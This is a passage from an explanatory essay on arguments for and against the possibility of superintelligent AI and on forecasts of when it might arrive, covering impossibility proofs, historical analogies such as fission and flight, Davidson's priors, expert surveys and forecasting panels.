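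Simon (2023), in an admiring review, called the book's central argument original. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects both the second premise and the third. He distinguishes a "logical cannot" from an "epistemic cannot". Turing's proof about the halting problem establishes a logical one, because it shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim a logical impossibility, but their evidence is that existing mathematics is inadequate. To argue that future mathematics will be inadequate too, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had ruled out the necessary mathematical revolution. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

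His objection to the third premise is stronger. Emulating a system means reproducing how it works in detail, while simulating it, in Rapaport's sense, means only producing the same results. AI requires only simulation, and the results only have to fall within the range of human ability. Growing errors then matter much less. Turing gave the reason when he argued that a digital computer can match a continuous machine without predicting its exact output. For example, a simulated atmosphere soon departs from the real weather but still produces realistic storms.

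Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI would have to act in a world full of complex systems, but people already do this with partial and often mistaken models of that world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. In the first edition they wrote that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse competently on almost any subject, though they still make mistakes. The argument does still give good reason to think that emulating a brain neuron by neuron would be extremely difficult.

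### The difficulty of learning

The most technical argument comes from cognitive scientists and computer scientists who accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, argues that creating such AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast for anyone ever to supply them. Any system that developers produce in the next few decades would then be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

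Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. She samples pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The program *A* must satisfy

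Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 25%. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program passes at 25.01%. Dr Ingenia's method may even fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success is not negligible.

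The proof works by reduction: a fast solution to her task would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard. In the hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Anyone with a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task could do it as follows:

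1. Run the method on the examples, treating strings as situations and labels as behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

One of the runs will almost certainly produce something better than chance if a perfect program exists, and none can if no short program beats chance. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and if they are right, Dr Ingenia cannot have one.

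The theorem depends on the assumption that no fast randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems, because both the procedure above and Hirahara's proof use random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than P not equalling NP, and nobody has proved either.

The theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that Lean has checked, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but P versus NP is still open. A method can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. For a problem of size 10,000, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 100 million, one that takes 2 to the power √*n* needs about 10³⁰, and an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰⁰⁰. The refutation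 does not affect the theorem, although it removes a common reason for expecting the time needed to solve NP-hard problems to grow exponentially.

The main objection is that the theorem is about data sources in general, not human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the proof uses one symbol for two things. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, it stands for the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any source of data that a fast program can sample. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew in outline. Some sources cannot be learned quickly, such as labels from a cryptographic function designed to be hard to invert. Human behaviour is highly structured by comparison; for instance, people's chess moves follow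 the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would also imply that even learning to separate dark images from bright ones is intractable.

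A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for a learning method's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make it suit some kinds of data better than others. One possible repair relies on the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. When they use pen and paper, they write down intermediate steps, and including those steps in the data may make learning easier. He claims only that nobody has proved that human-level AI is unlearnable, not that he has shown it is learnable.

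The argument's limit on program length is another weakness. Hirahara notes that in his hard cases, a standard method for solving linear equations easily finds a program that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program exists. AI developers rarely need the shortest possible program, and they can buy more memory.

The theorem is also about imitating people, whereas superintelligence means outperforming them. A chess move better than any human would play lies outside *B*ₛ, so Dr Ingenia would have to count it as a failure. The theorem does not cover a brain emulation made from scans either, because its developers would not be working from samples of behaviour.

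Pretraining a language model is fairly close to Dr Ingenia's task, since the model learns from samples of human writing. These models predict human text far better than chance, even in very long passages. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems seem human-like only in lenient tests and that rigorous tests show the difference. That may be true, but the theorem's standard is barely above chance, and a model can easily meet that standard while failing a strict test of human-likeness.

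### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine minds in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. The man follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols by rules. Many philosophers disagree, and a common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

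The dispute makes no difference to what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the answers are excellent. Anyone who believes that good answers require real understanding has to reject his scenario, and so can't use it to argue for a limit on AI. Superintelligence is a matter of performance, so if Searle is right, a machine could be superintelligent without understanding anything. Searle also accepted that some machines can have minds, since, as Rapaport points out, he described our bodies and brains as machines.

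### Three meanings of "impossible"

If superintelligence is impossible without qualification, no machine could achieve it. If it is impossible by a particular method, that method will fail however much money and time people spend on it, but another might work. If it is very hard, nobody has ruled it out, but it would take knowledge or resources that people don't yet have.

| Argument | The most it could support | What it would apply to |
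|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Impossible by this method | Digital computers matching people at recognising certain mathematical truths. A device that used the same physics as the brain might still do it. |
| Dreyfus | Impossible by this method | Human-like common sense from hand-written rules |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Very hard | Detailed emulation of a brain with existing mathematics |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Impossible by this method | A fast learning method that works on every source of data |
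| Searle | None of the three | Understanding, with performance taken for granted |

The entries for Lucas and Penrose and for Dreyfus are generous because they assume that disputed steps are correct. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which classifies a wider range of sceptical arguments, similarly concludes that even those researchers can state formally are far from proven. Usually the relevant cognitive science is too undeveloped, or the mathematics covers only the worst case, which can be much harder than the typical one.

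## Why possibility says little about dates

Even if superintelligence is possible in principle, nobody knows how many discoveries are still needed to build it or how fast researchers will make them. If ten hard problems remain, solving them would take a decade at one a year, but two centuries at one every twenty years.

Human brains show that intelligence can exist, but this was just as true in 1800, so it cannot explain why a machine should match the brain in this decade rather than in some other century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) report a contrary view in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolved intelligence should make us confident of creating our own "in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

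### Fission, flight and fusion

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about turning one element into another. He warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*. The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in a newspaper, and while crossing a London street he thought of a way to get that power. If some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron split its nucleus, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

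Szilard did not know which element would work. He wrongly suspected beryllium because the accepted mass of helium contained an error, and physicists showed little enthusiasm for his idea. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%. Fermi's team started the first working reactor on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Szilard's idea, by the dates in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

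Wilbur Wright misjudged his own work even more badly. In August 1901 he and his brother Orville went home discouraged from testing a glider that had set a distance record but produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In his written account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur said he had predicted fifty, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. Less than two and a half years after the glider tests, on 17 December 1903, the brothers flew a powered aeroplane for 59 seconds, having corrected a faulty number in the standard formula for lift and tested some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*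 dates the first practical aeroplane, which could turn and stay up for half an hour, to October 1905.

Controlled fusion has been slow by comparison. Research began in earnest in the early 1950s, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got about 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid. More than seventy years after the work began, no fusion plant sells electricity.

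In 1955, fusion power looked closer than fission power had in 1933. Physicists knew that fusion powers the sun, knew which fuels to use, and had already tested a hydrogen bomb. In 1933, Leo Szilard had only the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and he had the wrong element in mind for it. Anyone judging by how much was already known would have expected fusion power to take less time to develop.

The kind of work that remained made the difference. Szilard's scheme lacked one crucial fact, and once Hahn and Strassmann had supplied it, a wartime government paid for most of the rest. Fusion researchers have to keep fuel dense and stable for long enough at around 100 million degrees, and a power company would need them to do it cheaply. Nobody knows which of the two cases superintelligence resembles more. Three technologies are also a poor sample. Flight and fission are famous because they worked,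 so we would probably overestimate how often an unpromising idea suddenly succeeds if we judged by them.

### The first-step fallacy and the missing fire alarm

Hubert Dreyfus warned against assuming that a first success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that every later improvement, however small, brings the goal closer. He called this the "first-step fallacy," a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon as it climbs, but it can't climb higher than the top of the tree.

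The rule-based programs that Dreyfus criticised fit this description well. So do chess programs, which improved for decades without getting closer to general intelligence.

But the comparison is persuasive only because we already know that trees are short. The Wrights' gliders were also a first step, and they did lead to an aeroplane. To judge whether a first step will lead to the goal, we need evidence about the method itself, such as whether it keeps working on harder and more varied tasks, and whether anyone can identify a limit that it will reach. Early success can be evidence, though not proof. Someone who had watched the 1901 glider cover 389 feet had more reason to think powered flight was near than someone who had only seen birds fly.

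Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the opposite warning in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought the students were mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argued that AGI has no such alarm, because there will be no event after which everyone agrees that it is close.

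He also argued that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists directly involved. His examples included Wilbur Wright and Fermi. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born.

The reader had noticed a gap in the reasoning. Yudkowsky's examples are technologies that did arrive, and a forecaster needs to know something else: of all the technologies that seem decades away, how many arrive within five years? Suppose that 5% of the technologies people are working on will arrive within five years. Suppose also that 80% of these seem decades away now, as do 95% of the others. The chance that a technology which seems decades away will arrive within five years is then

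(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2%.

The chance was 5% before taking into account how far off superintelligent AI seems. On these invented numbers, Yudkowsky is right that seeming far off is very weak evidence that it will arrive late, but seeming far off is also no reason to expect it early.

Yudkowsky's claim that nobody will recognise a sign of imminent AGI has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, creating art and driving as tasks that people once proposed as such signs. Machines have now done all of them, and there is still no agreement that AGI is imminent. This may be because people ignore every sign, as Yudkowsky would expect, or because the tasks were poor signs, as Dreyfus would. For chess, at least, Dreyfus's explanation is better, since the people who did not expect AGI soon after Deep Blue's victory were right.

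### What evolution shows about difficulty

An existence proof might be more informative if we also knew how the example came about. Chalmers's argument from evolution uses such knowledge, and Shulman and Bostrom set out a version of it in four steps, which in outline are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
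4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably succeed before too long.

They examine the second step most closely. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who evolved and can ask how hard the process was lives on a planet where it succeeded, so we would find ourselves on such a planet either way. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because observers can collect evidence only from places where observers exist.

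Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, each in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that more people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number favors heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads becomes one half.

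The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more planets would then contain people like us. In the simplest version, it multiplies the odds of that view by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any evidence from biology. More strangely, it implies that anyone who sees even a tiny chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can learn nothing about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we evolved, so we have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

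Some intelligent animals are not our close relatives. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. So did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Observer selection guarantees only that these abilities appeared among our own ancestors, so their appearance in other lines means that evolving a clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not extraordinarily hard. But evolving the nervous system itself, which happened only once, or whatever separates a person from a crow could still have been that hard. No other species has human-level intelligence today, though people may have taken the place that such a species would have filled.

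The timing of our evolution is also informative. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet remains habitable. If intelligence requires *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Among similar planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is therefore

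(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

For seven hard steps, the economist Robin Hanson calculated this probability as 21%. For thirty it is about 0.1%, so evolution probably did not need that many hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

Even if there were only a limited number of hard steps, each one could have been extremely hard. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour, when we hear only about the burglars who succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years to pick will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour. One such step in our past could make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late appearance makes such rarity likely. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared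 on Earth much sooner, and that it would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet.

The evidence from animals and timing gives the evolutionary argument moderate support. It makes AI look less difficult than it might have been, especially to someone who thinks the hard part is designing a brain rather than getting life started. But the argument contains no date until its fourth step, which Shulman and Bostrom simply grant. Fusion is a reason to doubt that step, because it has occurred in stars without any foresight for billions of years, and engineers still cannot do it commercially. Researchers also cannot get a date by planning to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the relevant nervous systems would take more computing power than another century of hardware progress at the past rate would supply. Shortcuts could reduce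 the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom had no way to tell which.

### A forecast from almost no evidence

A person can still forecast when AGI will arrive knowing only that it is possible, that people are trying to build it and that they have not yet succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and asks what this person should believe. Each year the person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

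The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower first-year probability, *p*. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is then

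1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*p*).

To find the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years, first multiply together the chances of failure in each of them:

(*n* + 1/*p* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*p*) × (*n* + 1/*p*)/(*n* + 1/*p* + 1) × …

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before it, leaving (*n* + 1/*p* − 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

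The field is now seventy years old. Assuming that AGI in Davidson's demanding sense does not exist yet, the chance that it will arrive in the next ten years is

- 10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 300 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6% if *p* is 1/300
- 10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 100 − 1) = 10/179 ≈ 5.6% if *p* is 1/100

For the next five years, the period used here for "imminent", the results are about 1.3% and 2.9%.

Nearly everything depends on *p*. Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, based on several rough comparisons. Scientific fields have often achieved ambitious goals, taking a median of 75 years in the 11 cases he lists, although he picked cases that succeeded. Inventions that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a value below 1/130. Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics each had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson calls all these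 arguments fairly weak.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI, since the 1950s, are only a slight reason to lower the estimate. If *p* is 1/300, they reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. The reduction is small because someone who starts with that value already expects a long wait. The formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years, or by 2255. A forecast far below 2% for the next decade would have to rest on a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

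#### Counting researchers or computing power

Treating every year alike ignores how much the field has grown. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. He uses the growth in AI papers, about 11% a year, as a guide to growth in research effort, and compares it with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Growth of 11% contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. If that growth continues and *p* is 1/300, the past seventy years count as 174 and the next ten as 25. The chance of AGI in the next decade becomes

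25 ÷ (174 + 25 + 299) ≈ 5.0%,

nearly double the 2.6% from counting years. It does not rise by the full factor of two and a half because the past failures count for more as well.

Counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest training run raises the estimate further. Davidson's results in 2021 for the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
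|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The compute estimates are higher mainly because Davidson expected computation to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036 while spending on it also grew. He used a cautious figure of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion for the most expensive training run by that year. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which already exceeded the cautious figure. Another reason is that half the weight in the central compute estimate goes to versions that start counting much later than 1956, on the view that earlier computers were too weak for their failures to mean much.

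Davidson averaged over the different methods, allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

#### Why specific evidence should count for more

Research is not really a series of identical trials. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial and called the approach useless. Davidson agrees that the model is unrealistic but argues that this changes the results less than one might expect. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order. It gives AGI almost no chance in the early years, but after about fifty years its yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This is because the model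 contains no information about how many steps researchers have already completed.

A forecaster usually has some information of that kind. If someone in the 1930s had predicted the first nuclear reactor only by counting the years without one, their estimate of the chance of a reactor would have been slightly lower in 1940 than in 1937, although the discovery of fission in 1938 should have raised it a great deal.

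Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can outweigh the starting estimate. Suppose a forecaster begins with the 5.6% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of about 0.059 to 1. She then observes something ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. Her odds rise to 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37%. If the observation were instead ten times as likely when AGI is further off, her probability would fall to about 0.6%. Judging the observation correctly matters much more than choosing between 1/300 and 1/100.

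In 2021 Davidson thought his method's near-term probabilities were too high, because it ignored how far the best AI systems were from AGI. A person still in isolation today would not know that AI had since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is evidence for raising the probabilities. However, a forecaster who adds such evidence must avoid counting it twice. The 15% estimate already includes the rapid growth of computing power, so that growth is not a reason to raise the estimate. Better AI systems are not a reason either, to the extent that anyone who knew about the extra computing power would have expected them.

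## What experts and forecasters expect

Davidson's method uses almost no knowledge of AI. The obvious way to add some is to ask people who build AI or have a record of good forecasts. Thousands have given dates for human-level AI, and the middle estimates run from the next few years to the twenty-second century. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

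In 2016 the research group AI Impacts began its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when they expect AI to reach dozens of milestones. Two of these amount to human-level AI. One is when machines can outdo human workers at every task, and the other is when they can do so in every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round, and Grace and colleagues reported the next two.

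| Round | Responses | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between the first two rounds and by thirteen years over the next fourteen months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. In 2023, AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon", and the group does not appear to have published them since.

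The 15% response rate could have biased the results. To limit this, AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only vaguely in its invitations. It also compared respondents with non-respondents. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected machines to manage every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

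### How three answers become one curve

The researchers fitted a gamma distribution curve to each respondent's three answers. This type of curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. The researchers then averaged the curves' probabilities for each calendar year.

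In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tried curves that match all three points and found that the combined result hardly changed. The method of averaging mattered far more. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not have worked, because the researchers had recorded "never" as 100 million years, which made the mean answer for an even chance of automating every occupation about 784,000 years.

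Adamczewski uses medians and gives the tasks and occupations questions equal weight, which yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice here. Still, two defensible ways of analyzing the same answers give dates for a 50% chance that are 26 years apart.

### Tasks, occupations and the wording of questions

The 2023 survey's forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds. This is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it did not put the occupations question to more sceptical researchers.

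Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have imagined employers actually replacing people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

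Answers also depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the number of years, and this effect of wording is easier to measure. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed numbers of years. The median respondent in the first group saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After fitting and averaging, the 50% dates for the two groups are about 2040 and 2057, or 17 and 34 years from 2023. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate answer.

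Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it covered 20% of the distance in that time, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years. This method assumes no acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been slower.

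Readers mostly see the earlier of the two headline dates, which is the one for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

All these dates are for human-level AI. AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task, and to estimate how soon after that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers in 2023 were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. In 2016 they were 10% and 50%, so opinion about this step barely changed despite years of surprising progress.

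Combining these answers gives a rough forecast for superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and a 60% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years, the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 50% × 60% = 30%. It should be somewhat higher, because human-level AI could arrive after 2047 and still lead to superintelligence by 2077.

In an older survey, estimates differed widely between groups of respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave a median 90% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, those who replied gave a median of 50%. The combined median was 75%, but Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion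 about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference and only 29 from the most-cited list. People who choose to work on general intelligence presumably think it achievable, and they were also the most likely to respond.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes a sample of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

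The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered three rounds of questions. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the experts' figure for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the panelists had been asked to estimate what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. A panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 25%. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI.

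The panel's AGI dates come from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition. These dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives an overall chance.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives by 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
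| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, and the error can be large. Suppose three experts give AGI chances of 95%, 80% and 30% by 2100. If it arrives by then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of about 86%, 16% and 15% by 2050, with a median of 16%. The error for the real panel is probably smaller, but an exact result would require each member's pair of answers.

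The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, and their median date was 2047, three years before the experts'. Both groups had raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 since first giving them in the summer of 2025. On a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

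The panel expected faster progress in software than its late AGI date might suggest. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The forecasts must therefore allow most of the remaining twenty years for AI to progress from day-long programming tasks to nearly all the work of every profession, and for the panel to agree that this has happened.

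The AGI dates the panel gave in the spring appear to be its latest, because later waves covered other subjects. Wave 9, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes and other harms. Wave 10, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about health, wealth and happiness. The panel gave its AGI dates before the autumn's proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis.

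### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its main AGI question has attracted nearly 2,000 forecasts and asks when someone will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from instructions, given suitable robotic equipment
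- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a standard test covering dozens of academic subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

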